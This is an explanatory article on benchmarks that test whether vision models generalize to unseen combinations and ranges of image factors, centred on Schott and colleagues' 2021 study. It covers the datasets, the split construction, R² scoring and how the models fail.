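# Large-scale tests of vision models on unseen factor combinations and value ranges

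## What do these tests ask of a vision model?

A vision model is a computer program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a description of it, such as a label or a position. Developers train the model on example images and then test it on images it has not seen. Usually both sets come from one shuffled pool, so they are statistically similar, and a high score is little evidence of how well the model would handle other kinds of images. Around 2020, several research groups began running a stricter test. They take images in which they control every property of the scene, hold back those with certain combinations of properties or ranges of values, train a model on the rest, and check whether it can describe the images they held back.

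In the best-known study of this kind, *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches. None of the approaches succeeded on every test.

### An image as the output of a renderer

A factor of variation ("factor" for short) is a property of an image that one can change while leaving all the others alone, such as the size of an object or its horizontal position. A factor value is one setting of a factor, for example the third of six sizes. Schott and colleagues collect the factor values of an image into a list y = (y₁, …, yₙ) and treat the image x as the output of a graphics program g, the renderer:

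x = g(y)

Given the list "heart, third size, upright, tenth column, fifth row", the renderer g draws exactly that heart. If the picture measures 64 by 64 pixels, g turns five numbers into 4,096. The model, f, must recover the five numbers from the pixels, so a perfect model would be the inverse of g, f = g⁻¹.

In these tests, the model must name the shape in an image and report its position, size and rotation. An image classifier only has to name the shape, so it can answer "heart" wherever the heart appears.

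Schott and colleagues assume that g is smooth and that it is injective, meaning that two different lists of factor values never produce the same image. The task requires injectivity because if two lists produced the same image, no model could determine from it which list was correct.

### Three image sets

The image sets in most of these studies come from earlier research on disentangled representations. A representation is the internal code that a model computes from an image. It is disentangled if each factor has its own component, so that a change in the object's size changes one number in the code and barely affects the rest. *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016) presented such codes as a way to achieve zero-shot inference, the correct handling of cases absent from training, and proposed a protocol for comparing how well models had separated the factors. Such comparisons require images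 with recorded true factor values.

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released *dSprites* through the AI company DeepMind. They call it a "unit test" of disentanglement, after the programming term for a small check on one piece of behaviour. Each image shows one white square, ellipse or heart on a black background. They list six factors, but later papers count five because the colour is always white. They chose step sizes meant to make every image different, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn. Schott and colleagues point out that dSprites therefore breaks the assumption that g is injective. This makes some of the models' error on rotation unavoidable.

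A year later Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, placed the object in a simple coloured room. Most later papers call the dataset Shapes3D. Three of its six factors are the colours of the floor, the wall and the object. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, used it alongside dSprites to compare two methods for learning disentangled codes. They considered it more complex than dSprites because its scenes have shadows and a background.

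Both sets are computer drawings. Cameras have lens errors and real surfaces reflect light in complicated ways, and when Gondal, Wuthrich and colleagues (2019) wrote *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, nobody knew how well the methods would do on actual recordings. So the group, based mainly at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, built a closed, evenly lit box in which a robotic arm holds a 3D-printed object in front of three cameras at different heights, while a rotating table changes the background colour. The arm moves about two axes, in 40 steps each, and the group photographed every combination to make the MPI3D dataset. They also produced two simulated copies with the same factors, one practically indistinguishable by eye from the photographs and the other deliberately crude. The objects in MPI3D have symmetries too, but their axes of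 symmetry never line up with the arm's movements, so the arm's position remains visible in the image and the difficulty with rotated squares does not recur.

| Set | Factors, with the number of values | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape 3, size 6, rotation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 |
| Shapes3D | floor colour 10, wall colour 10, object colour 10, size 8, shape 4, viewing angle 15 | 480,000 |
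| MPI3D | object colour 6, shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, first arm axis 40, second arm axis 40 | 1,036,800 in each of three versions |

Each dataset contains every combination of its factor values exactly once, so its total is the product of the numbers beside it. For dSprites, that is 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280. Gondal and colleagues write that MPI3D has "four" shapes, but they name six, and only six gives the right total.

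Schott and colleagues also created CelebGlow, a dataset whose factors are less geometric. They took 1,000 artificial faces from a generative network and varied each across every combination of six levels of smiling, six of blondness and six of age, giving 216,000 images.

### Why ordinary photographs will not do

To test whether a model can recognise a large heart without having seen one in training, a researcher must be certain that the training images contain no large hearts. She also needs many test images of large hearts, in different positions and at different angles. With a complete, labelled set of images, she can create both the training and test sets by filtering on the labels.

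A photo collection offers neither, and making it larger helps little. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, checked which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Most pairs never occurred, and even plausible ones such as "tiny seat" or "melted apple" were rare or missing. The paper attributes this to combinatorial explosion, meaning that visual attributes can combine in so many ways that most combinations will stay underrepresented however large the collection grows. The researchers therefore ran their own experiments on small controlled sets, including Shapes3D and the eight-year-old dSprites.

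Photographs also lack a record of the true factor values. Kim and Mnih note that without known factors, as with face photographs, researchers can judge a disentanglement model only by varying one component of its code at a time and deciding by eye whether the reconstructed picture changes in a sensible way. They found this too slow and too subjective for a reliable comparison of methods. When the factors are known, researchers can score each model numerically.

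A complete set also lets a researcher trace an error to one factor, because she can compare two images that differ only in that factor. In photographs of different objects, the background, lighting and distance usually differ too.

These tests give up realism. Kim and Mnih concede that their notion of disentanglement suits synthetic data with independent factors better than most realistic data, because it does not allow for factors that are correlated or depend on one another. A model that passes on dSprites may well fail on street scenes. Failure on dSprites seems to be stronger evidence, because a model that cannot handle a white heart in a new position on a black background would probably not find the task easier with clutter. But a model trained on richer images might learn to generalize better, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

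### Training support and the four splits

The training support is the set of factor combinations that can occur in the training images. An image is in-distribution (ID) if its combination belongs to the training support and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. For example, two shapes (heart and square) and two sizes (small and large) give four combinations. If the training images are all small hearts and large squares, the training support contains two of the four, and a large heart is OOD even though the training images include hearts and large shapes.

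Researchers divide an image set into training and test images in four ways:

- **Random split:** training and test images come at random from the same full set, so hearts and squares of every size turn up on both sides.
- **Composition split:** every factor value occurs in training, but certain combinations occur only in the test, as when training has small hearts and large squares and the test has large hearts.
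- **Interpolation split:** some values from the middle of the range occur only in the test, as when training has small and large hearts and the test has medium ones.
- **Extrapolation split:** values beyond one end of the training range occur only in the test, as when training has small and medium hearts and the test has large ones.

The random split is the baseline. Because each combination appears only once in a complete set, even a random test image shows a combination that the model never saw in training. But the training images are spread across the whole set, so they almost always include a near neighbour of the test image, such as the same heart one column to the left or one size larger, and every combination was equally likely to be chosen for training. A good score on the random split shows that the model can learn the task. The main result is how far the score drops from there to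 the OOD splits, which Schott and colleagues measure with R², a score that reaches 1 when every prediction is exact.

### Why a model that has learned the mechanism should pass

Between training and test, the researchers change which lists y occur but keep g the same. The renderer draws a large heart in the test by the same rules it used for the small hearts and large squares in training, which is why Schott and colleagues call g an invariant mechanism. A model that has learned how each factor acts on the image, such as what enlarging does to an outline or what a shift to the right does to the pixels, has inverted g. The inverse of g gives the right answer for both large and small hearts, so the model should score about as well on all four splits. If a model does well on the random split and badly on the others, it has not learned the mechanism, or has learned it only for the part of the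 factor space that the training images covered.

The model might instead have learned to infer size from shape, which predicts size perfectly in a training set of small hearts and large squares. It could detect the notch at the top of a heart and output "small" without measuring anything. It would then get every training image right and every large heart wrong. The renderer can vary shape and size independently, so the correlation exists only because of how the researchers selected the training images. Machine-learning researchers call reliance on such accidental correlations shortcut learning, and Schott and colleagues mention it as a suspected cause of OOD failures in general.

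The difference also matters because it affects how much training data a model needs. A model that works from statistical regularities needs images that cover most combinations of factor values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Varying the colour in dSprites across ten values would raise it from 737,280 images to more than seven million. A model that has learned each factor's effect separately should need far fewer images, because the five factors of dSprites have only 113 values between them (3 + 6 + 40 + 32 + 32), and ten colours would bring that to 123.

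How much a failure proves is open to doubt, because many functions agree with g⁻¹ on the training support but differ outside it, and the training images alone give no reason to prefer the right one. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the model has to invert g globally after seeing only part of the domain, and that standard statistical learning theory does not directly apply because it assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution. A model can therefore find the right function only through its inductive biases, the preferences it gets from its architecture, training method or earlier training data. The tests compare these biases, and it is an open question whether any general-purpose bias could be enough to pass them.

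This doubt is stronger for extrapolation splits than for composition splits. In a composition split, the model has been trained to output every individual factor value, and only the combination is new. An extrapolation split requires outputs that the model never had to produce in training, such as a position further right than any it saw. Failure on composition is therefore a worse sign for a model than failure on extrapolation.

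A model can pass some of these tests with very little understanding of the scene. In Shapes3D, for example, the wall always fills the same region of the picture, so a model can determine its colour from one fixed spot, even when the combination of colours is new.

### How this differs from adding noise or blur

A more familiar way to test robustness is to add noise, blur or artificial snow to the images in an established photo benchmark and measure how far a model's accuracy falls. Schott and colleagues say their benchmark differs because corruption introduces a factor that was absent from training, whereas their tests only recombine, interpolate or extrapolate factors that the model has already seen vary. In terms of the renderer, the factor tests change y and keep g fixed, while blur replaces g and leaves y unchanged.

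The two kinds of test also require different behaviour. A classifier should be invariant to corruption, so its output should not change when snow is added to a photograph of a dog. A model that reports an object's position has to be equivariant to position, so that when the object moves ten pixels, the reported position moves with it. A network can be good at ignoring changes and poor at measuring them, so a high score on corrupted photographs is weak evidence of how well it would measure a heart larger than any it has seen.

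## How are training and test images separated, and how is success scored?

Schott and colleagues reserve some values of each factor for testing. Images with at least one reserved value go into the test set, and the rest go into the training set. For the extrapolation split on dSprites, they reserve the two largest of the six sizes, the last 8 of the 40 rotations, and the last 7 of the 32 positions on each axis.

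They reserve no values of shape, which has no natural order, or of factors with only two values, such as object size in MPI3D. (They do split MPI3D's object colours, whose numbering is arbitrary too.)

### How many images remain for training

On dSprites, the training set for extrapolation keeps all 3 shapes, 4 of the 6 sizes, 32 of the 40 rotations and 25 of the 32 positions on each axis:

3 × 4 × 32 × 25 × 25 = 240,000 images

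The training set contains 32.6% of the 737,280 images. No factor has more than a third of its values held out, but an image goes into the test set if any of its factor values is held out, so the test set contains about two thirds of the images.

For the interpolation split, Schott and colleagues reserve the same number of values but spread them through the range, choosing sizes 1 and 4, every fifth rotation, and seven scattered positions on each axis. The training set again has 240,000 images. For the random split, they draw the same share of images at random, so training set size can't explain why a model does worse on extrapolation than on the random split.

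For the composition split, Schott and colleagues instead reserve values for training, and any image with at least one of them becomes a training image. On dSprites, the reserved values are the first four rotations and the first three positions on each axis. The remaining 3 × 6 × 36 × 29 × 29 = 544,968 images, or 73.9% of the set, are used for testing.

| Set | Training images, interpolation and extrapolation | Share of set | Test images, composition | Share of set |
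|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 3 × 4 × 32 × 25 × 25 = 240,000 | 32.6% | 3 × 6 × 36 × 29 × 29 = 544,968 | 73.9% |
| Shapes3D | 8 × 8 × 8 × 6 × 4 × 12 = 147,456 | 30.7% | 9 × 9 × 9 × 8 × 4 × 14 = 326,592 | 68.0% |
| MPI3D | 5 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 36 × 36 = 311,040 | 30.0% | 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 34 × 34 = 749,088 | 72.2% |

The table of split sizes in Schott and colleagues' appendix gives these percentages under the wrong headings, with "train" and "test" swapped in every row. For dSprites extrapolation, it lists 32.6% under "test" and 67.4% under "train". The main text correctly puts about 30% of the images in training and 70% in the test. Anyone who relies on the table alone will think the models were trained on more than twice as many images as they were. The appendix also lists only five sizes for dSprites, although the extrapolation split reserves size number 5, which exists only if there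 are six sizes, numbered from 0.

Many test images in the extrapolation split have more than one unfamiliar value, meaning a value absent from training. On MPI3D, 61% have exactly one and 39% have two or more. Schott and colleagues therefore also define a subset of test images with exactly one unfamiliar value, to check, for example, whether an unfamiliar size also worsens the model's estimate of position. This subset is empty in the composition split, because each individual value occurs in training.

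The size of the gap a model must interpolate across depends on the factor. When Schott and colleagues reserve position 15 of 40 for the interpolation test on MPI3D, training still includes positions 14 and 16. Camera height has only three values, so reserving the middle one leaves only the lowest and highest for training.

### The L-shaped training set

On MPI3D, the composition split involves only the two axes of the robotic arm, which determine the object's horizontal and vertical position. Each axis has 40 values, and Schott and colleagues train on the images in which at least one axis takes one of its first 6 values. On a 40 × 40 grid of positions, these training images form an L that covers 444 of the 1,600 cells. The test images fill the remaining 34 × 34 block of 1,156 cells.

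The paper's main text describes this as training without the images in "a particular corner" of the space of factor values. On MPI3D, that corner is 72% of the space, which is larger than the word might suggest.

In the dSprites training set, objects in most positions (841 of 1,024) appear only in the first four rotations. The other 36 rotations appear only in the reserved columns and rows along two edges of the picture. All test images show one of these 36 rotations in one of the 841 positions away from those edges.

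The usual illustration of composition, which trains on small hearts and large squares, does not match any of these splits. Schott and colleagues hold out no shapes or sizes in their composition splits, so large hearts appear in training on dSprites. The illustration is also harder than the actual splits in one respect, because shape perfectly predicts size in its training images. The L-shaped training set always includes the region where the two strips cross, which is like adding small squares to the illustration's training images.

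### Compared with withholding a few combinations

If Schott and colleagues had instead withheld only the 6 × 6 block of positions in the corner of the MPI3D grid farthest from the L, the test would cover 2% of the grid. Each position value in the block would still appear in training with 34 of the 40 values on the other axis, and a test image would be an average of 2.5 steps from the nearest training image that differed only in position.

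In the actual split, each horizontal position outside the reserved strip appears in training with only 6 of the 40 vertical positions. Test images are on average about 12 steps from the nearest matching training image, and at most 34. In the random split, a typical test image has four neighbours one arm step away, and the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is about 76%.

The L also introduces a correlation between horizontal and vertical position. The two are independent in the full set, but within the L their correlation is about −0.58, because whenever one value is above 5 the other must be 5 or less. A model can learn to rely on this during training, and it will then be wrong on every test image, because both values are above 5 in all of them.

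On another measure, though, the split is mild. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*) grade composition tests by how many factor values a test image shares with the most similar training image. With I factors, this number ranges from 1 to I − 1, and earlier studies used both extremes without making the choice explicit. Camposampiero and colleagues place the benchmark of Schott and colleagues at I − 1, the easy end. This is correct for MPI3D, where changing one arm position can turn any test image into a training image, so six of the seven values match.

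Camposampiero and colleagues argue that a model can pass an easy test, where test images share most of their values with a training image, without separating the factors. For example, a model might have a single joint code for shape and size, with one entry for each pair. It can handle a new combination of shape, size and colour if that pair of shape and size appeared in training, but it has no entry for a new pair. The researchers therefore recommend tests in which some images share only one value with any training image. They trained more than 5,000 models on six image sets, and in most cases accuracy rose with the number of shared values.

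Camposampiero and colleagues give the whole benchmark a single grade, but its composition splits differ between image sets. On Shapes3D, no test image has the first value of floor colour, wall colour, object colour or viewing angle. Any three of a test image's values for these factors occur together in training, in images where the fourth factor has its first value, so only the four-way combination is new. On dSprites, the new combinations are three-way, of rotation and the two positions. On MPI3D, the pair of arm positions is itself new, so a model with a joint code for the two positions will fail. By Camposampiero and colleagues' argument, MPI3D should therefore be the hardest of the three splits and Shapes3D the easiest. Their grade also does not reflect how much of the space is missing from training, which they treat as a separate choice and hold fixed in their own experiments.

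Does the L contain enough information to solve the task at all? Uselis and colleagues measure coverage by the number of combinations in which each factor value appears, and they prove that two per value can be enough. The proof requires a linearly factored representation, an internal code in which the vector for a combination is the sum of one vector for each factor value. With such a code, a model can work out the vector for an unseen pair of arm positions, such as (20, 30), from three pairs inside the L:

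code(20, 30) = code(20, 0) + code(0, 30) − code(0, 0)

The L provides six combinations for every withheld position, and the proof needs only two. So a model with the right kind of code could pass the composition test on MPI3D, and failure means training did not produce such a code. A similar sum can't be computed for the extrapolation split, because position 38 appears in no training image and so has no vector to add.

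### The R² score

The models output a number for each factor, and Schott and colleagues score the numbers with R², the coefficient of determination. For factor i,

R²ᵢ = 1 − MSEᵢ / σᵢ²

MSEᵢ is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and true values over the test images. σᵢ² is the variance of the factor, the average squared distance of its values from their mean. Schott and colleagues first rescale every factor to run from 0 to 1, which does not affect the score because it changes the error and the variance in the same proportion.

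Horizontal position in MPI3D takes 40 evenly spaced values, so its variance is (40² − 1)/12 = 133.25 squared steps. An R² of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 1.2 steps, 0.9 to about 3.7 steps, and 0.5 to about 8 steps.

For R², Schott and colleagues use the variance over the full image set, whereas the more common definition uses the variance of the values in the test. Among test images with horizontal positions from 36 to 39, the variance is only 1.25, so a model that was consistently two steps off would score −2.2 under the common definition, compared with 0.97 under theirs. Their definition makes scores comparable across splits because an error of a given size lowers the score by the same amount in each one.

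Dividing the squared error by each factor's variance does not make scores comparable across factors. Camera height has three values and a variance of 0.67, so a model that is always one step off scores −0.5 on that factor. The model would have to be off by 14 steps on horizontal position to score as low.

### Why 0 is not the floor

A model scores 0 if its mean squared error equals the variance, as happens when it always predicts the mean and the test covers the whole range evenly. Schott and colleagues write that a score of 0 indicates random guessing, which is slightly imprecise, because a model that picked values at random would have an error of twice the variance and a score of −1.

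In the OOD splits, even the mean can score far below 0. In the extrapolation split on MPI3D, the horizontal positions in training run from 0 to 35 and their mean is 17.5. Suppose that a model always predicts 17.5. On the images with positions 36 to 39 its errors are 18.5, 19.5, 20.5 and 21.5 steps, so

MSE = (342.25 + 380.25 + 420.25 + 462.25) / 4 = 401.25

R² = 1 − 401.25 / 133.25 ≈ −2.0

Now suppose the model predicts 35, the highest position it met in training, for all of these images. Its errors are 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, so the mean squared error is 7.5 and R² is 1 − 7.5 / 133.25 ≈ 0.94. The score is high even though the model has not extrapolated at all, because the withheld positions are so close to the edge of the training range that predicting the edge value produces only small errors.

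The composition split has a similar effect. The mean horizontal position is 11.7 in the L and 22.5 in the test block, so a model that always predicts 11.7 scores about −0.6.

Most images in the extrapolation test have a familiar horizontal position, because they are in the test on account of some other factor. Only one in seven has a position from 36 to 39, which dilutes the effect of a model's behaviour on the new positions:

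| Strategy for horizontal position | R² on positions 36 to 39 only | R² on the whole extrapolation test |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 17.5 | −2.0 | −0.12 |
| Exact on familiar positions, 17.5 on new ones | −2.0 | 0.57 |
| Exact on familiar positions, 35 on new ones | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The same calculation for all seven factors gives reference points for MPI3D extrapolation, assuming the published score is a plain average over the factors. A model that always predicts the training mean scores about −0.30. A model that predicts every familiar value perfectly scores about 0.31 if it predicts the training mean for new values, and about 0.78 if it predicts the nearest familiar value. A score of around 0.3 is therefore compatible with perfect predictions within the training range. Camera height and background colour account for most of the shortfall in the nearest-value case, because each has only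 three values and an error of one step lowers the score a lot.

Schott and colleagues clip negative scores to 0 in their charts and print the unclipped values, multiplied by 100, in the appendix. On MPI3D extrapolation, 7 of the 17 approaches have a negative average. The lowest is −421 (−4.2 on the ordinary scale), for a network that processes each pixel together with its coordinates. The chart shows this network at 0, the same as a model that scores −0.04. The network's standard deviation is 287, so a few very bad runs may account for much of its low average.

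Camposampiero and colleagues score their models more strictly, by exact match, counting an image as correct only if the model gets every label right. Predicting 35 for positions 36 to 39, which scores 0.94 on those images under R², would score zero. Their models also choose each value from a fixed list of labels instead of producing a number. During training, a model learns not to choose labels that are never correct, so failure on extrapolation is almost inevitable in this set-up, and none of their models extrapolated successfully. A model that outputs a number can at least go beyond its training range, which makes R² the fairer measure for extrapolation, as long as one compares the score with what the simple strategies achieve.

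## What did the benchmark of more than 2,000 models find?

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that was a standard choice for image recognition in 2021, is a clear example of the main result. Schott and colleagues trained it on the photographs in MPI3D. It predicted all seven factors almost perfectly on the random split, with an R² of 1.00, but scored only 0.26 on the composition split, 0.29 on interpolation and 0.22 on extrapolation.

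This was one of 17 approaches. The results depended heavily on the image set. On Shapes3D, nearly all the models passed two of the three out-of-distribution tests.

### The 17 approaches

Schott and colleagues chose approaches that build in different inductive biases, and they fall into three groups.

Four of the approaches are unsupervised or weakly supervised. They learn an internal code from images without access to the factor values, and a small supervised network then learns to translate the code into those values. β-VAE compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, with a penalty (weighted by the number β) that pushes the components of the code towards independence. Ada-GVAE trains on pairs of images that share some of their factors, without labels for which ones. SlowVAE and PCL (permutation contrastive learning) use the order of images in time. SlowVAE is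 based on the idea that few factors change from one moment of a video to the next, as Schott explains in the doctoral thesis *Selected Inductive Biases in Neural Networks To Generalize Beyond the Training Domain* (2021).

Ten approaches are fully supervised. They learn the factor values directly from labelled images, and they differ in the design of the network:

| Network | What its design builds in |
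|---|---|
| MLP (multilayer perceptron) | Nothing specific to pictures; every pixel has its own weights |
| Plain CNN (convolutional neural network) | The same small filters slide over the whole picture |
| CoordConv | A CNN that also receives the coordinates of each pixel |
| Coordinate-based network | One small network processes each pixel together with its coordinates, and the results are pooled |
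| Rotation-equivariant network, smaller and larger | When the picture turns, the internal features turn with it |
| Spatial transformer | The network first shifts, turns or rescales the picture, then passes it to a CNN |
| ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 50 or 101 layers, with connections that carry a layer's input past it |
| DenseNet | Each layer receives the output of all earlier layers in its block |

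The last three approaches are two ResNets and a DenseNet pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned on the benchmark images.

The plain CNN has about 380,000 weights for colour images, and ResNet-50 has roughly 60 times as many. Its design follows the encoder in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020). Four layers of filters reduce a 64-by-64-pixel image to a 4-by-4 grid with 64 numbers in each cell, and a further layer turns those 1,024 numbers into 256.

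Schott's thesis uses the CNN as the standard example of an inductive bias. A filter that has learned to detect an edge in one place detects it everywhere, so a CNN needs far fewer weights than an MLP. The benefit is less clear when the network must output an object's position. In the plain CNN, the layer after the filters computes the position using separate weights for each of the 16 cells. If an object was rarely in the right-hand cells during training, the weights for those cells have had little training.

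The list has no vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. The spatial transformer is an older, unrelated design. Researchers at Google had introduced the vision transformer in October 2020, nine months before the benchmark appeared. Eight of the ten supervised networks are convolutional, so the benchmark mostly compares variants of one family.

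### What "more than 2,000 models" consists of

The benchmark has many more models than approaches because Schott and colleagues trained every approach separately for each image set and each split, and repeated each run with different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the order of the images. The supervised approaches had 3 seeds. The unsupervised and weakly supervised ones had 10 seeds for each setting of their main parameter. For β-VAE and Ada-GVAE, the benchmark follows *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, which lists six values of β.

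A rough count for the three older image sets, with four splits each, comes out as follows:

| Group | Runs per image set and split | Runs on 3 sets × 4 splits |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE and Ada-GVAE | 2 approaches × 6 settings × 10 seeds = 120 | 1,440 |
| SlowVAE and PCL, one setting each | 2 approaches × 10 seeds = 20 | 240 |
| Fully supervised | 10 approaches × 3 seeds = 30 | 360 |
| Pretrained | 3 approaches × 3 seeds = 9 | 108 |
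| Total | 179 | 2,148 |

This total is a lower estimate because it leaves out CelebGlow and any search over settings for SlowVAE. About two thirds of the models are versions of β-VAE and Ada-GVAE with different settings and seeds. The 13 supervised and pretrained approaches make up only about a fifth of the models, though they account for most of the variety in network design. Counting each approach once per image set and split would give 204 models.

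The repeats are still useful because, as Schott notes in the thesis, networks that perform equally well on familiar data can perform differently on OOD data even when only the random seed differs. A single run per approach could therefore mislead, and three runs are not many for a network as erratic as the coordinate-based one.

The whole experiment took about 20,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, or a little under ten hours per model.

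### How bad is a score of 0.26?

The ResNet-50 scores on MPI3D, which look as if the network had solved a quarter of the task, are easier to interpret when compared with simple strategies that involve no generalization. This comparison again assumes that the published score is a plain average over the seven factors.

| Split | ResNet-50 | Simple strategy | Score of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
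| Composition | 0.26 | Exact on the other five factors, training mean for both arm positions | 0.54 |
| Interpolation | 0.29 | Exact on familiar values, one step off on missing values | 0.78 |
| Extrapolation | 0.22 | Exact on familiar values, training mean for missing values | 0.31 |

ResNet-50 is below the simple strategy on all three splits. In the composition split only the pairing of the two arm positions is new. If the network reads the other five factors perfectly, its average R² on the two arm positions must be

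(7 × 0.263 − 5) / 2 ≈ −1.58

which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 18.5 steps on an axis of 40. A model that placed every test object at position 5 on both axes, the edge of the strip that it knows from training, would be off by about 20 steps. So either ResNet-50 is almost that wrong about the arm, or it also misreads factors that have nothing to do with the arm.

The interpolation score is harder to explain by the missing values alone. On camera height and background colour, a network that answers within its training range is at most one step off. Even if the simple strategy guessed the missing arm positions at random, its score would fall only from 0.78 to about 0.70. So ResNet-50 almost certainly misread some factors whose values it had seen in training. Schott and colleagues find that models usually read the familiar factors well when a single factor is unfamiliar, so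 much of the error may come from images with two or more missing values.

Lack of capacity can't explain these results, because the same network scored 1.00 on the random split.

### Where the models succeeded

On Shapes3D, nearly all the models solved the composition and interpolation splits. Schott and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, in which the scene layout is fixed and several factors are colours. A model can identify a colour without learning how the factors combine. In MPI3D, by contrast, the two arm axes together determine where the object is and how it looks, so a model has to separate their effects.

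The order of difficulty fits the argument of Camposampiero and colleagues, which implies that Shapes3D should have the easiest composition split and MPI3D the hardest. This is some evidence for their account, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways for it to be conclusive.

The second exception is dSprites, where the plain CNN did as well on interpolation as on the random split. This CNN was not pretrained and had far fewer weights than the ResNets, so a model doesn't need to be large or pretrained to fill small gaps in a factor's range.

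The gaps are small, though, and the score penalizes small errors only lightly. A model that predicts every familiar value exactly and every missing value one step off would score about 0.96 on dSprites interpolation and, if the missing values are not next to each other, about 0.97 on Shapes3D. The same model would score only 0.78 on MPI3D, which has three-level factors. A model can therefore succeed at interpolation on dSprites and Shapes3D just by staying close to values it has seen.

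The models still failed to extrapolate on Shapes3D. Part of the difficulty may come from the way the dataset numbers its ten hues, in order around the colour wheel starting at red. The last two are reserved for the test, so a model trained on hues 0 to 7 has to predict 8 for purple and 9 for pink. But pink is next to red on the wheel, and the model has learned to predict 0 for red. Nothing in the training images indicates that the numbers keep rising towards pink. Size does not have this problem, since a larger object is further along the same scale.

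### CelebGlow

The failures on the geometric datasets could be specific to small objects in empty scenes, so Schott and colleagues created CelebGlow to test models on faces while still controlling the factors. It uses Glow, a generative network that OpenAI researchers published in 2018. Glow converts a face into a list of numbers and back without loss, and certain directions in the space of those lists correspond to visible attributes. Moving a face's numbers along the "smiling" direction and converting them back gives the same face with a broader smile. Schott and colleagues produced the six levels of smiling, blondness and age in this way.

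The labels thus record how far the face has moved along each direction, not exactly how blond it looks. The starting faces presumably differ in hair colour, so a fair-haired face at the first step may look blonder than a dark-haired face at the third. A model has to account for these differences, which makes the task less clean than reading the size of a white heart.

Even so, scores fell less from the random split to the OOD splits than they did on MPI3D. There are a few possible reasons:

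- Glow's training faces were aligned, with eyes and mouth in about the same place in every picture. CelebGlow therefore shares the fixed layout that Schott and colleagues hold responsible for the good results on Shapes3D.
- Each step adds the same displacement to Glow's numbers, so the change from the fifth level to the sixth resembles the change from the fourth to the fifth. Real smiles need not be so regular.
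- One step of error on a six-level factor lowers R² by 0.34 on the affected images. On the three-level factors of MPI3D it lowers R² by 1.5.

The milder drops complicate the paper's conclusion that generalization is markedly worse on more realistic image sets than on artificial ones. MPI3D, the set of real photographs, has severe drops, but it also has the hardest composition split and the coarsest factors. CelebGlow looks more like a photograph than dSprites does, yet its drops are mild. Comparing the photographs in MPI3D with its two simulated copies on the same splits would be a cleaner test of realism.

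### What the authors claim

Schott and colleagues conclude that no tested model succeeds in all settings, though their results show that models do succeed on some tests. The three older datasets have three OOD splits each, for a total of nine tests. Nearly all the models solve two of these, and the plain CNN's performance doesn't drop on a third, interpolation on dSprites.

According to the paper's abstract, all of the models struggle to generalize, regardless of supervision or architecture. Schott's wording in the thesis, that the models "mostly struggle to generalize", is more careful and fits the Shapes3D results better. The paper's title claims only that the models do not generalize "strongly".

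A single model that passed all nine tests would refute the paper's conclusion. That conclusion rests only on the approaches that Schott and colleagues trained, so a transformer or a network with more suitable training data could refute it without contradicting any number in the paper. Success on Shapes3D alone would not be new, since nearly every model in the 2021 study already managed the composition and interpolation splits there. The photographs of MPI3D are a much harder test, and good results on only the easier datasets would not show that a new method had solved the benchmark.

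## What do the models predict when they fail?

A low R² score shows that a model's predictions are far from the truth, but not whether they are too high, too low or scattered at random. Schott and colleagues therefore looked at the predictions themselves, mostly on test images with exactly one unfamiliar value, such as a heart that is larger than any in training but sits in a familiar position.

### One unfamiliar factor at a time

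On these images, Schott and colleagues compute R² separately for the unfamiliar factor and the familiar ones, and use R² on the random split as an approximate upper bound.

On the familiar factors, the models score close to that bound, though with much larger variance. Most of the loss comes from the unfamiliar factor. The interpolation test shows the same pattern on MPI3D and dSprites, but on Shapes3D the models predict even the unfamiliar factor almost as well as on the random split.

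So a typical model locates an oversized heart about as well as an ordinary one and gets only its size wrong. Schott and colleagues call such models "modular" and see the result as partly contradicting common criticisms of neural networks.

"Modular" here describes only a network's outputs. The network could encode size, shape and position in the same internal units, and its last layer could still combine those units into accurate separate predictions. Other researchers call a network modular when its neurons fall into clusters. In preliminary experiments, Schott and colleagues found no correlation between the two kinds of modularity.

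The result also covers only images with a single unfamiliar value. On the full MPI3D extrapolation test, ResNet-50 scored 0.22 and DenseNet scored 0.07. A network that predicted familiar values exactly and used the training mean for the rest would score 0.31. Either these networks mispredicted familiar factors when several values were unfamiliar, or their predictions for the unfamiliar factors were worse than the training mean.

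Some factors also hurt performance more than others. Camera height in MPI3D is one of the worst, and Schott and colleagues point out that it changes where other things, such as the tip of the robotic arm, appear in the image.

### Different networks, similar errors

Schott and colleagues next compared the models' predictions for the unfamiliar factors, both between architectures and between models that differed only in random seed. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

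On MPI3D, Shapes3D and dSprites, every pair of models correlates at 0.57 or more, and every model correlates with the truth at −0.48 or less. Models with the same architecture and different seeds usually resemble each other most, so the architecture has some influence on the errors. CelebGlow is the exception, with some models correlating weakly but positively with the truth. (The paper gives 0.57 for these "low" correlations too, which is probably a misprint.)

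The negative correlations seem to suggest that the models predict smaller values for larger objects. There are less strange explanations.

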